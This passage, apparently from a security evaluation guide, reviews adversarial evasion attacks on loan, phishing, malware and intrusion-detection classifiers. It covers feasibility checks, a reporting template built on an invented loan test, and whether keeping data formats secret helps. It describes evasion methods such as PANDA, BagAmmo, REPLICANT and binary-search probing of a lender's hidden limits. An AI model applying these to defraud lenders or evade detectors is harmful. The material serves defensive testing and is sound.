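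Using the same mined constraints to attack and to judge is harder to spot, because the results look good. For example, CaFA's records all satisfied Valiant's constraints after the repair, although those constraints miss most impossible records. A better check would use rules that the attack did not use. Ben-Tov and colleagues wrote five such rules for the phishing data, including that the percentages of empty and external links cannot add up to more than 100. They used these rules to measure the quality of the mined constraints, but a tester could also use them to judge the altered records. If nobody can write rules by hand, the tester can at least mine the constraints for judging from separate records, so that an attack gets no credit for matching patterns that occur only by chance in one sample.

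A feature vector can also pass every written rule and still match no real object. *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Bunzel and Siwakoti, 2026) reports this problem with PANDA, an attack that hides malicious traffic by changing only the time between packets. PANDA converts 235 packets into a greyscale image with one row per packet, alters the timing columns, and converts the image back into packets.

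The altered images clearly changed the detector's error while they were in memory. When the researchers saved the packets as an ordinary capture file and read it back, the error returned almost to its original value, and the traffic looked malicious again. Saving the file undid part of the change because a capture file stores times in whole microseconds and each packet has to come after the one before. The images were also not quite realistic, because they store each time as 32 bits and the attack shifts a bit by as much as 0.5, which can leave it halfway between 0 and 1.

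This also affects tests of defences. One of the two defences that Bunzel and Siwakoti propose caught 99.7% of the altered images, but it examined the versions in memory, which nobody could have sent over a network. The other caught 98.6% of the traffic read back from files, but that traffic had already lost much of its power to fool the original detector. Neither figure measures how well the defence would stop a working attack.

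To check for this mistake in any domain, the tester builds the real object, passes it through the system's own feature extraction and queries the model again. If that is too much work to do for every record, the tester can check a random sample of the successful ones to estimate how many still succeed.

### A reporting template

The entries below describe an invented test that matches the loan example. A real report would replace each one.

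| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Access to the model | Labels only, 1,000 queries per application |
| Informed attacker's constraint knowledge | Field types, permitted values and the instalment formula, from the service's documentation |
| Uninformed attacker's constraint knowledge | Field names only |
| Fields the attacker can change | Amount, term, instalment, purpose and stated income |
| Same for both attackers | Algorithm, limit on the size of the change, queries, random seeds; settings tuned on raw success |
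| Feasibility check | Rules that the lender's engineers wrote independently of the attack; they accept 99% of genuine test records and reject 95% of deliberately broken ones |
| Inputs attacked | 1,000 applications that the model correctly rejected |
| Raw success rate | Uninformed 70%, informed 40% |
| Feasible success rate | Uninformed 5%, informed 40% (42% counting successes from either attack) |
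| Queries per application that the live system would reject | Uninformed 900, informed 0 |
| Test on the real system | Engineers submitted 20 of the informed attacker's successful records to a copy of the service, which approved 18 |
| Not covered | Whether an applicant with the altered details would deserve the loan |

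## Whether hiding the data format protects a model

In the invented loan test, the attacker who knew the constraints got eight times as many feasible records approved as the one who didn't. A lender could take that gap as a reason to keep its data format secret.

A lender can hide which features its model uses, such as the time of day an application arrives, or how it encodes them, such as the cut-offs that sort income into five bands. Either secret loses its value once an attacker learns it. The lender could also add constraints that are hard to satisfy even for an attacker who knows them, and these could keep working after a leak.

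### Hiding which features the model uses

Suciu and colleagues observe that security companies tend to keep features secret rather than algorithms, for instance by adding undisclosed features to a malware detector. They tested feature secrecy on a network that reads handwritten digits. The attacker trained a surrogate model on images with the border cut off, then altered such images to fool it. The researchers restored the border and gave the altered images to the real network.

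| Share of pixels hidden | Success on the attacker's own model | Success on the real model |
|---|---|---|
| None, full access to the real model | 80% | 80% |
| 32% | 67% | 3% |
| 62% | 86% | 7% |

Each row covers 100 attempts, so the difference between 3% and 7% means little. The gap between the last two columns matters more, because an attacker who cannot query would expect most of these images to work.

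The attacker in this test also cannot change the pixels they don't see. Another experiment helps separate the effects of these two limits. An attacker who knew everything but could change only 62% of the image still succeeded 80% of the time, and one who could change 41% succeeded 34% of the time. Hiding a third of the pixels therefore weakened the attack mainly by making the surrogate a poor copy of the target. Hiding 62% of them also prevented the attacker from changing useful pixels.

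Suciu and colleagues conclude that feature secrecy is a promising defence. But the attack's success rate also fell to 10% when the surrogate had one layer fewer than the target, and to 18% when the attacker had only 70% of the training data. The attack transferred badly whenever the two models differed, so its low success rate may reflect its own weakness more than the strength of feature secrecy. The test also used pixels, which have no relation constraints for an attacker to get wrong.

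A stronger attack on Android malware detectors lost much less. McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *REPLICANT*, trained a program on a surrogate to choose which pieces of harmless code to insert into malware and when to query the target. The target returned only a label and allowed 20 queries per app. The researchers used three feature sets, with 379, 10,000 and 11,912 features, and compared the trained program with simply submitting apps that had already fooled the surrogate:

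| How the surrogate differs from the target | Success with up to 20 queries | Success without adapting |
|---|---|---|
| Training data only | 96.6% | 59.4% |
| Type of model | 87.4% | 44.7% |
| Features | 78.8% | 42.5% |
| Features, type of model and training period | 73.0% | 41.3% |

Attackers did about 18 percentage points worse with the wrong features. Yet an attacker with the wrong features and 20 queries did better than one with the right features who could not adapt. The feature sets overlap, and the smallest is a subset of another, so even attackers with the wrong features knew something about the right ones. They also edited real apps, which kept every sample valid regardless of which features the detector used.

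In *Adversarial RL for Port-Scan Evasion*, North, Kaluskar and colleagues (2026) varied more directly how much the attacker knew about the detector's features. A port scan checks which services on a computer accept connections. Their attacking program learned to disguise a port scan from a live detector, and after each probe it received the detector's verdict on whether that probe looked normal. The program saw either none of the detector's 154 feature values, the 20 most important or all of them. The researchers call these settings black-box, grey-box and white-box, although even the white-box attacker doesn't know the model's parameters.

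| Detector | No features visible | 20 visible | All visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 92.9% | 61.9% | 76.9% |
| Convolutional network | 84.3% | 84.9% | 98.1% |
| Simple neural network | 97.6% | 96.3% | 98.3% |

These are evasion rates at the end of training. Hiding the features noticeably helped only the convolutional network. The XGBoost results show that the program learned badly from the extra input, and its results with 20 features varied widely between runs. They don't mean that knowledge harms an attacker, who can always ignore it.

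Some of the evasion was also useless. With more features visible, the program attacking XGBoost increasingly sent a type of packet that got the same reply whether a port was open or closed, so the scans that escaped detection revealed nothing about the computer.

The program needed verdicts on 10,000 probes, and few intruders get that much feedback. According to Apruzzese and colleagues, an intrusion detector normally sends its alerts to an administrator. An intruder sees the outcome only if the system automatically blocks suspicious traffic, or if they can read its logs or run their own copy. These tests suggest that a defender gains more by restricting access to verdicts than by hiding features.

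### Hiding how the features are encoded

An attacker can also work out a hidden encoding from the model's answers. Some Android detectors map which functions in an app call which others. They can group functions by class, package or broader family, and the attacker may not know which grouping a detector uses.

*Black-box Adversarial Example Attack towards FCG Based Android Malware Detection* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) presents an attack for this situation called BagAmmo. It inserts function calls that never run but change the map at every level of grouping. It keeps a separate population of candidate changes for each possible grouping, submits altered apps, and uses the detector's "benign" or "malicious" answers to improve the candidates. The search gradually settles on the grouping the detector uses.

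BagAmmo fooled 32 target systems with an average success rate of over 99.9%, and the researchers say that dozens of queries are enough. The attacker knew that the detector used a map of function calls. Hiding the encoding therefore gave almost no protection against someone who knew the general feature type and could query the detector.

Secrecy can work better against an attacker who gets no answers from the model. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025) describes a small test on a model that predicts a probability distribution over outcomes. An attacker who knew neither the training data nor the model's starting assumptions could still shift the average prediction a little, but never made the model predict a chosen distribution. The paper links this to "security through obscurity". Because the attacker lacked knowledge of the model and its data, the result doesn't show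 what hiding the format would achieve.

### Adding constraints that are hard to satisfy

Simonetto and colleagues tried a defence that keeps nothing secret. They took pairs of important fields that the attacker can change and added a new yes-or-no field for each pair. The new field is the *exclusive-or* (XOR) of two comparisons, which means that it is 1 if exactly one of the two values is at or above its average in the training data:

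new field = (value 1 ≥ average 1) XOR (value 2 ≥ average 2)

Suppose the average loan is 15,000 and the average income is 70,000. A borrower who asks for 10,000 and earns 60,000 is below both averages, so the new field is 0. If an attack raises the stated income to 80,000 but leaves the field at 0, the record is infeasible, because exactly one value is now above average and the field has to be 1.

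Simonetto and colleagues chose XOR because it has no gradient. The field stays the same until a value crosses its average and then jumps, so a gradient attack gets no warning. They retrained the models with the new fields, told the attacker about the fields and their constraints, and ran their genetic search, MoEvA2, again. They also tried adversarial retraining, which adds feasible adversarial examples to the training data. The table gives MoEvA2's feasible success rates:

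| Model | No defence | Added fields | Adversarial retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans, neural network | 97.48% | 80.43% | 85.20% |
| Botnet, neural network | 100% | 0% | 0.8% |
| Loans, random forest | 41.51% | 19.73% | 3.90% |
| Botnet, random forest | 5.41% | 6.63% | 4.67% |
| Malware, random forest | 39.30% | 28.52% | 37.69% |
| Phishing addresses, random forest | 31.89% | 20.99% | 22.14% |

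The added fields lowered the success rate on every model except the botnet forest, where it rose by about five records out of 389. Retraining a model with extra fields could easily cause a change of that size.

The attacker knew every rule, so these results measure how difficult the attack is without any secrecy. Publishing the formula for the new fields would not change any number in the table. To measure what secrecy adds, a tester would have to repeat the attack on the same retrained models with an attacker who does not know the new fields exist.

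The difficulty may come partly from how the attack searches. An XOR is easy to compute, so an attacker could recalculate the new fields after every change and never break the rule. MoEvA2, as described, instead changes fields more or less at random and relies on penalties to make them consistent. Flipping a yes-or-no field also uses up much of the distance the attack is allowed to move, even if the underlying income has barely changed.

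In a real lending system, the lender's software would calculate the new fields, so the borrower would only have to find an amount and income that the retrained model accepts. A fairer test would recalculate the fields automatically and measure distance on the original fields alone. Adding the fields might still help in that test, because the retrained model may be harder to fool.

Stronger attacks have appeared since. CAPGD, which Simonetto and colleagues published in 2024, recalculates fields that an equation determines, but they evaluated it on models with standard and adversarial training, not on models with the added fields. Dyrmishi and colleagues describe the added fields as the only defence in their review designed specifically for tabular data, and note that researchers rarely test attacks against such defences. Of the 19 studies that tested any defence, 18 used adversarial training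 or a variant of it. The fall from 100% to 0% on the botnet network is therefore a promising result, but against only one attack.

Adversarial training doesn't depend on secrecy either, but it can depend on what the attacker can change. McFadden and colleagues trained malware detectors against half of the code pieces available for insertion. An attacker with full access to the detector succeeded 8.7% of the time when limited to the same half, and 91.3% of the time with all the pieces.

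### How a secret format leaks

An attacker learns something about a system's constraints each time it rejects a malformed record. An error message such as "term must be 36 or 60 months" states a format constraint outright. A rejection without an explanation also helps if the attacker chooses the record well. If a service accepts a 60-month loan with an instalment of 222.44 but rejects the same loan at 222.50, the attacker can tell that it checks the instalment almost to the cent.

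Limits are particularly easy to find. Suppose a lender accepts amounts in steps of 100 up to 40,000 but secretly refuses to score any request above a certain level for a given income. An attacker can submit the middle amount, see whether the system scores it, discard half the range, and repeat. Nine applications are enough to find the limit among 400 possible amounts.

This only works if the attacker can tell a rejection for a malformed record from an ordinary refusal. The lender could return the same "rejected" for both, but then honest brokers would not know when they had mistyped a field. A difference in response time might still reveal whether the record reached the model.

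Researchers don't seem to have measured this kind of leak directly for classifiers. The nearest evidence is BagAmmo, which learned the encoding from answers about valid apps. Rejections could reveal constraints faster, because the constraints themselves trigger them, but they may also get the attacker's account suspended.

People who need the format can also reveal it. Any broker with the documentation can pass it on, and former employees may remember details that are not in it.

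Attackers with sample records can mine the constraints from them, although a complicated format can slow this down. Djilani and colleagues left CaFA out of their tests because the program it uses to find constraints couldn't handle the number in their datasets. But an attacker who changes only a few fields needs only the constraints that involve those fields.

An attacker can also succeed without learning the hidden features. Suciu and colleagues warn that secrecy doesn't stop anyone from changing a feature indirectly or finding a substitute for it. A borrower who overstates their income also lowers the ratio of instalment to income, even if they don't know the lender calculates it. Similarly, McFadden and colleagues' attacker inserted code chosen for one set of features and often fooled a detector that used another.

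The lender need not publish every internal limit. Without them, an attacker needs more time and queries, and some attackers will give up. The lender should still enforce its constraints on every record, because that blocks impossible records even when the attacker knows the rules.

### What a defender can claim

If a defender has tested only attackers who lack constraint knowledge, any claim of robustness has to name that condition. "The model resists 95% of attacks" would be misleading. For the invented loan test, an accurate statement might read:

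In our test, an attacker who knew only the field names got 5% of 1,000 correctly rejected applications approved with feasible records. We have not tested attackers who know the permitted values or the instalment formula. Forty brokers have documentation that contains both.

A defender who relies on keeping the data format secret should know who has access to it, and should stop citing the 5% figure once the relevant attackers could have obtained the format.

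Even the 5% applies only to the attack the defender ran. In the phishing tests described earlier, CaFA did far better than standard PGD even without the relations, so a defender who tried only PGD would have overestimated how well secrecy protects the model against a more careful attacker.

*Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* recommends basing claims about deployed models on tests that enforce valid feature constraints and separate the effect of an attack from the model's ordinary sensitivity to noise. If a defender relies on secrecy, the tests should also include an attacker who knows the data format, so that the defender can plan for that attacker's success rate in case the format leaks.
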